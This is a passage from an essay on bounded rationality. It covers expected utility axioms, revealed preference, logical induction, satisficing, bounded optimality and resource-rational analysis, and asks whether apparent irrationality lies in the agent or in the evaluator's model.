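# Bounded rationality and whether apparent irrationality lies in the agent or in the evaluator's model

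## What a judgement of irrationality compares

Bounded rationality is rationality for agents with limited information, time and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. He wanted to replace "economic man", economic theory's idealized chooser, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve any optimization problem. Real agents routinely fall short of this ideal, sometimes in ways that look irrational. But to judge an agent irrational, an evaluator has to describe what the agent wanted, believed and could have worked out, and that description may be wrong.

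The standard of comparison usually comes from decision theory, which studies how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. An agent, in this literature, is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.

### Preference, belief and expected utility

An agent who prefers one option to another ranks it as more desirable or more choiceworthy. A utility function represents this ranking by assigning higher numbers to the options the agent prefers. Utility is not the same as money or pleasure, and it need not be selfish, so someone who would rather give to charity than dine lavishly assigns the gift a higher utility. Agents seldom know what their acts will lead to, so the theory also needs degrees of belief. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident the agent is that something is true, and they should obey the laws of probability.

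The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6.

| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
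| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose that her utilities are 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. Her best choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between her utilities as well as their order.

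Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, proposed a way to measure those distances in 1926. The walker chooses between the middling outcome for sure and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the evaluator finds the chance of the best outcome at which she is indifferent. With the first set of numbers that chance is one half, because 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10. With the second it is one third, because 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so a walker with the first set of numbers would prefer to take the umbrella, while one with the second would prefer to leave it.

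### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic account of why a rational agent should rank gambles by their expected utility. They considered an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities, and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for the agent to rank lotteries this way. Those conditions are now the usual norm, meaning the standard of rationality against which an evaluator judges behaviour.

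Ordering combines completeness and transitivity. If an agent's preferences are complete, then for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether an agent must be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. A common weaker requirement, due to Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps in an agent's preferences as long as the agent could fill them without violating the other conditions.

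Transitivity means that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Its best-known defence is the money pump. Suppose someone accepts the first two comparisons but strictly prefers A to C. If she has A, she should be willing to swap it for B, and then B for C. She should then pay a dollar to swap C for A. She now has what she began with, less a dollar, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

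Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, there is some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. People often resist this when the worst option is death, insisting that no chance of dying, however small, would be worth ten dollars, yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of being killed.

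Independence means that a component common to two gambles should not affect how the agent ranks them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to one between coffee and juice, since the juice is equally likely either way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy all these conditions if and only if there is a utility function on which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices where nobody supplies the probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy his longer list of axioms, one can recover both its utilities and its degrees of belief from them. For example,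 if you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads more likely, provided that the prize is worth the same to you however the coin lands.

The theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. They leave open whether the agent computes expected utilities or has anything in its head that corresponds to them. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have argued that the same preferences can be described equally well as those of an agent who fails to maximize expected utility and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Something besides the preferences must therefore favour one description over the other. When an agent violates an axiom, no utility function fits its preferences among the options *as the evaluator has described them*, but one might fit if the options were described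 differently.

### Inferring preferences from choices

An evaluator needs to know the agent's preferences to apply these axioms, but mostly sees the agent's choices. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what an agent chooses. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who regarded utility as unmeasurable and wanted to remove it from economics. Later work connected revealed preference back to utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a strong enough consistency condition on choices yields everything that the theory of ranked utilities implies about consumer demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict what people will choose in situations where nobody has yet observed them.

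Some economists and philosophers go further and hold that preferences, at least in economics, are patterns in choice. Beck rejects this and discusses, among other reasons, a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because he has mistaken it for avocado cream. An observer who infers from this choice that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will predict badly what he will choose to eat next. Choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Economists can overlook this dependence when they model consumer choice, because they usually assume that the buyer already knows everything relevant about the goods. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, drew the harsher conclusion that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

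Choices are the main evidence economists have, and identifying preference with choice removes a risky inference. Beck replies that a safer inference is worth little if it leads to worse predictions and explains nothing, and the wasabi case supports him on prediction. But the case does not count against using choices as evidence of preference, as long as the evaluator also has evidence about beliefs. The dispute also affects which norms an agent can break, because if a preference is just a choice and the agent has to choose something, completeness holds automatically.

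### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories

Expected utility theory can serve as an account of how people choose or of how they ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reserves "descriptive" for theories that characterize and explain the choices people are disposed to make, and "normative" for theories of the choices they ought to be disposed to make. Expected utility theory predicts many real choices badly, which counts against it as a description but doesn't settle whether people ought to follow it.

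*Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988) added a prescriptive side, which concerns how real people, rather than idealized, super-rational ones, can make better choices. Norms still have a role in answering that question. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) describes the psychology of judgement as an applied field that aims to improve decisions, and argues that researchers cannot tell whether decisions have improved without criteria for good ones.

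Arithmetic shows the difference between a standard of correctness, a way of teaching people to meet it, and a description of what they do. The standard axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are correct, whether a child or an accountant does them. A good curriculum has to suit what the student can do, so the child and the accountant need different ones. A psychological account of how children add has to include their mistakes. Judging that a child has made a mistake also requires an assumption about what she was trying to do. If she sees a 2 and a 3 and writes 23, she has made a mistake if she was adding, but not if she was joining the digits.

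This last problem hardly arises for an agent making up its own mind. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, distinguishes using decision theory to guide one's own action from using it to assess an agent. Someone deciding can start from her own beliefs and desires, while an assessor has to attribute beliefs and desires to somebody else.

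### Behaviour, norm and agent model

A judgement of irrationality therefore depends on the behaviour, a norm, and an agent model, which is the evaluator's description of the agent's goals, beliefs, options and computing budget. Behaviour appears irrational when it violates the norm under that description.

An observer sees the walker set out without her umbrella when the forecast gives a 0.6 chance of rain. She has made a mistake under the first set of utilities but chosen correctly under the second. She has also chosen correctly under the first set if she missed the forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.4, because leaving the umbrella is then worth 6 to her and taking it is worth 5. The behaviour and the norm are the same in all three versions, and only the model differs. A longer record of choices allows more tests of the axioms, but the evaluator still has to decide which options in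 that record count as the same. A coarse-grained agent model treats as the same some things the agent distinguishes.

Each part of the model can go wrong in familiar ways.

| Part of the agent model | An everyday error |
|---|---|
| Goals | A colleague thinks a coffee lover fickle for drinking tea before a big meeting, when she wants to keep her nerves steady. |
| Beliefs | A guest seems to enjoy salt in his coffee, but he thinks the jar holds sugar. |
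| Options | A commuter appears to ignore the faster train, which did not run that morning. |
| Computing budget | A shopper with two minutes before closing time takes a decent phone plan and misses the cheapest of sixty. |
| What counts as one agent over time | A streaming account swings between horror films and cartoons because a father and his small daughter share it. |

The tea drinker is another of Thoma's examples. Beck explains that the modeller must describe the options finely enough to distinguish tea before an important meeting from coffee on a relaxed day in order to fit her choices to one consistent set of preferences.

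Savage pointed out that, to comply fully with his own theory, someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. An evaluator who ignores the time and effort that thinking takes will count a sensible guess as a failure. One response is to judge the agent against the best program its hardware could run, a standard called bounded optimality.

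The axioms are about preferences at a single moment, but experimenters collect choices one after another, which raises the easily overlooked question of what counts as one agent over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a criticism by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues that much of the experimental evidence for intransitive preferences treats choices made at different times as if they revealed preferences held at one time. A person who prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday may have changed her mind. The criticism removes some of the evidence that people's preferences are intransitive, though it does not show that they are transitive. It also weakens the money pump argument, since a customer who changes her mind between trades may have paid a fair price for each one.

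The norm can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer is a hard case for transitivity. He is wired to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up pays him $10,000 and adds an electric shock too slight to notice. It seems reasonable for him to prefer each step to the one before. But setting 1,000 is agony, so it also seems reasonable for him to prefer setting 0, even though setting 1,000 would earn him $10 million. If both preferences are reasonable, he violates transitivity without being irrational.

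Sometimes the agent is wrong. In *Individual differences in reasoning*, Stanovich and West (2001) consider four explanations for two decades of findings that people's answers depart from the norm, each of which would preserve the assumption that people are largely rational. The person may have had a momentary lapse, which is a real error but not evidence of a faulty way of reasoning. The task may have required more computation than the person could do. The experimenter may have applied the wrong norm, or the person may have understood the task differently and correctly answered a different question. If none of these explanations holds, the remaining one is that the person is systematically irrational.

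The same choice of explanations arises for machines. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find no unified definition of a rational agent in AI research. They argue that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, look irrational because researchers evaluate them by metrics that differ from the goals of their training. That puts the fault in the evaluator's account of the system's goals. But this claim about particular systems needs its own evidence, because a system can also be bad at what its developers trained it to do. When the behaviour of a person or machine conflicts with a norm, the question is whether the fault lies in the behaviour, the norm, or the evaluator's model of the agent.

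## Rationality for agents with limited computation

Savage's bettor has to compute a remote digit of pi, even if doing so costs more than the prize, because probability theory requires that if one statement implies another, an agent must be at least as confident of the second as of the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The agent must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she must be just as sure that the digit is not a 7. A sensible person who hasn't done the computation would put the chance at one in ten, which is incoherent under the theory whether or not the digit is a 7.

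Her uncertainty about the digit differs from uncertainty about a coin that landed out of sight, because she could work out the digit by thinking alone but would need new evidence to learn how the coin fell. Standard probability theory can represent only the coin kind of uncertainty, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

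People fall short of this assumption all the time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people know, but hardly anyone would find it in time. The textbook also discusses chess. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. Two ideal reasoners who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move. An evaluator who assumed logical omniscience would have to count every real game of chess as irrational.

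Savage wondered whether his decision theory could be improved by accounting for the effort of thinking, but suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. In one textbook example, an agent can turn left, turn right, or calculate which turn is better and then take it. An ideal agent already knows which turn the calculation would favor, so she can take it without the effort of calculating. Calculating is therefore never her best option. The theory requires someone betting on a digit of pi to know the digit, but it cannot represent the benefit of working it out.

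### Degrees of belief without logical omniscience

One response keeps coherence as the norm and accepts that real agents violate it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed an index of how incoherent a set of probabilities is, which lets an evaluator distinguish slight departures from gross ones. The statistician I. J. Good instead changed what the agent is uncertain about. He imagined an accomplice who knows the digit of pi and withholds enough information to leave the bettor uncertain. She can coherently doubt what the accomplice knows, even though she can't coherently doubt a mathematical truth. This gives her usable betting odds, but it replaces the question about pi with one about a person.

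In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the norm so that an agent has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one. Until the bettor has worked out the digit, her one-in-ten estimate breaks no rule. But the weaker norm leaves open which probability she should hold before she finds a proof, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, so it gives her no reason to prefer one in ten to nine in ten.

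To fill that gap, they returned to a traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee her a loss. According to the argument, a rational agent should never be open to one. Ellery Eells observed that this standard is too demanding for anyone who isn't logically omniscient, because the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not. Suppose he has computed the digit and found a 7. The agent, who puts the chance of a 7 at one in ten, will sell him a ten-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. He is certain to make ninety cents, even though she has done nothing foolish.

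Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, limits the bookie's computing power as well. It treats an agent's degrees of belief as prices in a market. Each logical statement has a share worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 0.4 on a given day, traders can buy or sell its shares that day for 40 cents. A slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians submitting checked proofs, adds theorems to a public list. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

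"Logical Induction" describes a trading strategy that shows how this constrains beliefs. The strategy compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not the case that..."), which is true in exactly the same circumstances. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 60, the trader buys as many shares of the cheaper one as there are dollars in the gap, here 0.2 of a share, and sells the same amount of the more expensive one. The trader spends 8 cents and takes in 12, and the two holdings cancel whether the statement is true or false, leaving a riskless gain of 4 cents. If the gap never closed, these gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices for the two statements have to converge. Similarly, an agent who kept paying 30 cents for shares in "this digit is a 7" on later and later digits would lose money to a trader who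 sold them to her, since only about a tenth would pay out. If no efficient method predicts those digits, her price has to settle near 10 cents.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the theorem that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of beliefs, represented as prices, meets the criterion relative to it. The construction starts from the fact that, for any single trader, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues merge a growing list of traders into one combined trader and set each day's prices so that it makes no trades. They require every strategy to respond continuously to prices, because a discontinuous strategy might trade at every price, for example by buying a share below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above.

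"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm designed for only two properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and shows that ten others on a list of proposed requirements for good reasoning follow. For example, the algorithm's probabilities come to match the frequency with which statements are true, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is a reason to think that resistance to exploitation captures something about good reasoning rather than just about betting.

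However, the guarantees hold only in the limit or with slow convergence, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An evaluator also cannot use the criterion to show from any actual record that an agent is irrational, because it concerns profits over unlimited time and no finite run of bad probabilities violates it. Nor does the criterion answer Savage's practical question, since a logical inductor would give the bettor sensible odds on the digit without helping her decide whether the digit is worth computing.

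### Satisficing

Simon asked when an agent should stop thinking and act. His best-known answer, from 1955, is satisficing, in which the agent sets a standard for what is good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes a traveller who will book a conference hotel room only if it costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes continental breakfast. Her rule treats a $149 room the same as a $100 one and ignores anything not on the list, such as a rewards programme. Nor can a strength in one respect make up for a shortfall in another. She may therefore pass over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. She would probably reverse the choice if she saw the two rooms side by side.

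An evaluator who inferred her preferences from the booking would conclude that she prefers the worse room. He could also wrongly conclude that her preferences are inconsistent, because she might book a different room the next day if the website reordered its list, even though she wanted the same things and followed the same rule.

Thorstad gives three reasons why such shortcuts can still be rational. They often strike a better balance between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. Some fuller calculations are beyond human ability, and nobody can be obliged to do what they can't. And in some settings, simple rules reliably outperform complex ones even if effort is ignored.

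An agent that uses a shortcut may still maximize expected utility, because it can do so without calculating it. Calculating can even get in the way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a musician, who would ruin the performance by stopping to calculate the expected utility of every possible next note. Habits and plans can serve the same purpose with less computation. For example, someone who has decided to go to the shop can keep walking without reconsidering at every step, unless something surprising happens. An observer who sees an agent act without calculating therefore learns very little about whether its acts are the best ones.

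Satisficing is less useful as a standard for judging agents. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) grant that it describes many real decision-makers and that one can sometimes calculate the best aspiration level. But the calculation applies only to agents that search until they find something good enough, so it doesn't show whether an agent with the same resources could do better with an entirely different procedure.

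### From the best action to the best program

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality. The differences are clear in tournament chess, where a player who runs out of time loses.

| Notion | What the agent achieves | In a timed game of chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action with the highest expected utility at every instant, as if thinking took no time | The best move, at once |
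| Calculative rationality | Eventually, the action that was best when it started thinking | The best move, perhaps long after the clock has run out |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, the best combination of a computation and the action it leads to | The best move that any line of analysis could find in the time available |
| Bounded optimality | The best overall performance that any program on its machine could deliver | The highest expected score of any program that runs on that computer |

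Standard decision theory is based on perfect rationality, which no real agent in a non-trivial environment has. Russell and Subramanian describe calculative rationality as the notion that AI researchers studied. They consider it of limited practical value because a calculatively rational chess program may choose the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

Metalevel rationality does not fully account for an agent's limited computation. Good proposed a similar idea in 1971, "type II rationality", which he defined as maximizing expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. In chess, a type II agent examines exactly those future positions that will lead it to the best move it can find before time runs out. But selecting those positions is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. If an evaluator counts the computation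 used for the analysis but not for selecting what to analyze, he still assumes that the agent has unlimited computation for that selection.

Bounded optimality avoids this by evaluating whole programs. A program includes whatever it does to control its own thinking, and all of that takes time on the same machine. The formula is:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

M is the machine, or "architecture", that runs the agent, and L_M is the set of all programs l that M can run. **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected value of running l on M, which is the sum over environments of each one's probability times the utility of the sequence of events that results in it. "Argmax" picks out the program with the highest V, called l_opt. An agent that runs l_opt is bounded-optimal.

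Here, whoever sets the problem defines the utility, and the agent need not represent it internally. An evaluator can therefore describe the machine perfectly and still misjudge the agent by scoring it against someone else's goals.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate some simple cases with an automated mail sorter, which has to read each letter's postcode and route the letter before the next one arrives. In a numerical example, a machine has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of eight seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure, for a value of 0.7. With a deadline of six seconds, it runs the 5-second procedure, for a value of 0.5.

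Now suppose that the deadline could fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, with equal probability. A signal marks the deadline, and the machine then acts on the best recommendation it has so far. Running all three procedures from fastest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25. Half the time the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the first procedure has finished. Three-tenths of the time it falls later, when the second has finished too. The expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The five-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, because it finishes in time half the time, while the seven-second procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No other order of the three beats 0.25. So a machine that always uses the five-second procedure is bounded-optimal here, although an observer who knew that the seven-second procedure was better and ignored the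 deadline would think the machine was wasting its abilities.

Limits on memory can matter as much as limits on time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players with unlimited reasoning know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. An evaluator who modelled these machines as unlimited reasoners would mistake their cooperation for an error.

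### Counting the cost of thought

Cognitive scientists have adapted this approach to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call a person resource-rational if she uses the feasible mental strategy with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking. In symbols:

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }, over all strategies h in H_B

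| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The person's brain, with its limits |
| H_B | All the mental strategies that brain B can carry out |
| h, h* | One such strategy, and the best of them |
| u(result) | The utility of the judgement or decision that the strategy produces |
| t_h | How long strategy h takes |
| ρ | The mental resources, such as attention or working memory, that it ties up meanwhile |
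| λ | What a unit of those resources would earn elsewhere per unit of time |
| E[...] | The average over what might happen, given the strategy, the brain, the environment and the person's starting situation |

Thinking about one decision takes time that an agent could spend on something else. A shopper's best strategy for evaluating a phone contract may therefore change when her other tasks become more pressing, even if the contract stays the same.

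An example shows how much this can change what an observer sees. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and its beliefs imply that the first is better with probability 0.7. It can't read off that number directly and can only sample from its beliefs, which means imagining one way things might be and seeing which option would be better. Each sample favours the first option with probability 0.7, and the agent follows the majority. With a single sample, it picks the first option 70% of the time and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The table gives the results for larger samples and the number of right choices the agent makes in the time it would take to draw 1,000 samples.

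| Samples per decision | Picks the less likely option | Chance of being right | Right choices if acting takes as long as 10 samples | Right choices if acting takes as long as 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.580 | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.614 | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.635 | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.650 | 38.2 | 6.07 |

Full computation would always pick the first option and be right with probability 0.700. If acting is quick, the agent does best with one sample, because three would slow it down by more than they would improve its choices. Full computation would beat this only if it took less time than about 3.3 samples. If acting is slow, a few extra samples add little to the total time, and the agent earns the most with seven, slightly more than with nine.

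The one-sample agent has a constant goal and accurate beliefs, and it earns as much as an agent that thinks by sampling can. An observer who assumes that it knows its own probabilities sees it choose the worse bet 30% of the time and seemingly change its mind at random when it faces the same choice twice. The observer might conclude that the agent has unstable preferences or can't reason about probability. That conclusion would be wrong because the observer misjudged the agent's computing budget, which is difficult to infer from behaviour.

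Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, studied this trade-off in general. Psychologists had found that people often seem to base decisions on only one or a few samples from their beliefs, which looks like too few for good reasoning. Vul and colleagues calculated how many samples would maximize reward over a long series of decisions, and found that the best number can be very small under reasonable assumptions about how long each sample takes. The argument depends on the agent having other uses for the time it saves, so it doesn't apply to someone who draws a single sample before an irreversible decision despite having plenty of time to draw more.

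The calculation shows that careless-looking behaviour *can* be a good use of limited resources. Lieder and colleagues tested whether this explains people's actual errors in the case of anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay too close to an initial number. On their account, a person starts from the anchor and adjusts step by step. Each step takes time, and later steps reduce the expected error less, so at some point another step is not worth the time and the person stops with an estimate still biased toward the anchor. If so, people should adjust less when time matters more, and further when accuracy matters more.

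*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) reports two experiments that varied the cost of time and the cost of error independently. The experimenters controlled what participants knew about the quantities they were estimating and let them spend as long as they wished on each estimate. As predicted, participants adjusted less when time was more costly and adjusted more when errors were more costly, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it.

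This is evidence against the idea that anchoring is a fixed flaw, unaffected by incentives. It is weaker evidence that people adjust by the *optimal* amount, because any theory on which people try harder when accuracy is rewarded would predict a change in the same direction. Showing optimality also requires comparing the size of the adjustments with the optimal size under the model.

### Deciding how to decide

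Critics have long worried that taking into account the time and effort of thinking leads to an infinite regress. Thorstad illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Deliberating takes time and effort, so she has to choose a way of deliberating as well as an amount. That choice takes thought too, so she needs a method for making it, and so on. If she can't act rationally until she has solved every problem in the series, she can never act rationally.

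Some theorists have tried to show mathematically that the series of decisions about how to decide converges on an answer. Thorstad doubts that the resulting problems are very relevant to those limited agents face, since each further level is harder to think about and soon brings little benefit. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and satisficing. But satisficing requires an aspiration level and an order of search, and people often deliberate about those too.

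Thorstad answers that the agent faces several separate problems: how much to save, how to deliberate about it, and perhaps how to choose a way of deliberating. Each has its own solution, and she needn't solve them all at once. She probably faces only the first few, because people have little voluntary control over higher levels of deliberation. Managing her own thinking doesn't require elaborate reasoning either, since she may be able to decide whether to keep going just from a feeling of confidence or unease.

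Bounded optimality is another response to the regress. It requires the agent to run the best program, but the agent need not have found that program by reasoning. A designer, a learning process or evolution could have supplied it. The regress is a problem for theories that require an agent to justify each step of its thinking before taking it, but much less of a problem for an evaluator judging the agent from outside.

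This reply leaves a second puzzle unsolved. If satisficing is a rational way to book a hotel, but it leads the traveller to an inferior room, was booking that room rational? The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", but most philosophers would like to avoid saying that.

Simon avoided it by calling behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so the booking counts as rational because the method was. Thorstad objects that this erases distinctions we need. In a well-known puzzle he uses, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Some evidence suggests that they manage their own thinking sensibly. They know a quick answer might be wrong, but checking every one would take too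 much effort, so a reasonable policy lets some errors through. If following a reasonable policy made the answer rational, "ten cents" would be a rational belief, but people who learn the right answer don't defend it that way.

Another option is to lower the standard for actions, so that a good enough choice counts as rational even when a better one was available. The philosopher Michael Slote defends such a view with the example of a homeowner who sells for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no delay or extra risk. Thorstad replies that if the extra money came with no drawback, she could at least give it to charity, so it is hard to see how turning it down could be rational.

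He proposes judging each level separately and requiring the best option at each. Satisficing was the right method if no other method had higher expected utility, taking into account the time and effort of thinking. The booking was right only if no other room had higher expected utility. So the traveller made an irrational booking after deliberating rationally. Thorstad makes the same point about a mother who takes out a loan she can't repay because urgent worries about food and schooling have used up her attention. She may have allocated her attention as well as anyone could, but taking the loan was still a mistake.

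This seems right to the extent that it separates two questions, but the most useful part for assessing an agent is Thorstad's insistence that the method usually deserves at least as much emphasis as the act. Even if the traveller's choice of room was irrational, it doesn't follow that she should change how she books hotels. An evaluator who infers from a bad choice that she is a bad decision-maker also needs to argue that she could have used a better method without requiring too much time or effort.

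### Tuned costs and intractable searches

If an evaluator can add a penalty for thinking to the model, he may be able to make almost any behaviour optimal. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012), in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, raised this objection to models that treat the mind as a near-optimal reasoner about probabilities. They argued that researchers can adjust the assumed starting beliefs, utilities, and relation between evidence and hypotheses in so many ways that the models become unfalsifiable.

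Resource-rational models give an observer one more quantity to adjust. In the sampling example, one sample per decision beats any larger odd number as long as acting takes less time than about 33 samples. An observer who sees the agent choose the worse bet 30% of the time, but doesn't know how long its samples take, can assume that this condition holds and call the agent optimal. If the agent instead chose the worse bet 13% of the time, the observer could assume that acting takes about as long as 100 samples and again call it optimal.

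Researchers can address this objection by fixing the costs before looking at the choices, or by changing them and predicting what will happen. The one-sample agent should draw more samples when its actions become slower, and should then choose the worse bet less often. If its error rate stays at 30%, that counts against the explanation. The anchoring experiments are tests of this kind, because the experimenters set the costs of time and error themselves. A model deserves much less credit if its author chose the cost of thinking after seeing the data, only to reproduce one error rate. The objection doesn't refute resource rationality, but it does mean that fitting the behaviour is not enough to show that the agent is rational.

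A further objection is that finding the best strategy may be harder than solving the problem the strategy is meant for. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with beliefs about just 50 logically independent propositions. Without simplifying assumptions, it needs a probability for every combination of truth and falsehood, which means more than a quadrillion (2<sup>50</sup>) probabilities. Researchers reduce such numbers by assuming, for example, that the next state of the world depends only on the present one. With 100 possible states and histories ten steps long, this assumption cuts the stored numbers from 100<sup>10</sup> to 990,100. Even then, exact calculation is usually infeasible, so designers use approximations.

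Defenders of resource-rational models often say that the models describe people only *as if* they had solved the optimization problem. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examined five interpretations of that phrase and concluded that none avoids the difficulty. If no feasible process could produce the optimal behaviour across the relevant range of situations, people are unlikely to behave as if they had computed it. Appealing to evolution or learning doesn't obviously help, because either would also have to search through an enormous number of strategies.

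The objection is stronger against the claim that people *are* optimal than against optimality as a standard. By definition, some program that can run on the machine meets the standard of bounded optimality, but there may be none that is perfectly rational. The boundedly optimal program can still be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs, and they decline to say which is best. They also developed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, partly because it seemed more tractable.

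An evaluator can often show that a program falls short of bounded optimality without knowing what the optimal program is. For a chess program, he only needs to find another program that has a higher expected score on the same computer with the same time limit. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the first program is optimal. If his only evidence against the program is a better move that a much larger machine found overnight, he hasn't shown that it plays badly for the computer it has.

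## The argument that the evaluator's model can be at fault

An evaluator can give an agent a fair computing budget and still misjudge it by misdescribing its options. A woman might rank morning coffee above tea, and tea above night coffee, which would keep her awake. An evaluator who records only "coffee" and "tea" sees her choose coffee over tea at breakfast and tea over coffee after dinner. No ranking of the two drinks fits both choices, so she looks inconsistent. But her ranking of the three outcomes is consistent, and the evaluator has used "coffee" for both the best and the worst of them.

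### When merging outcomes creates a contradiction

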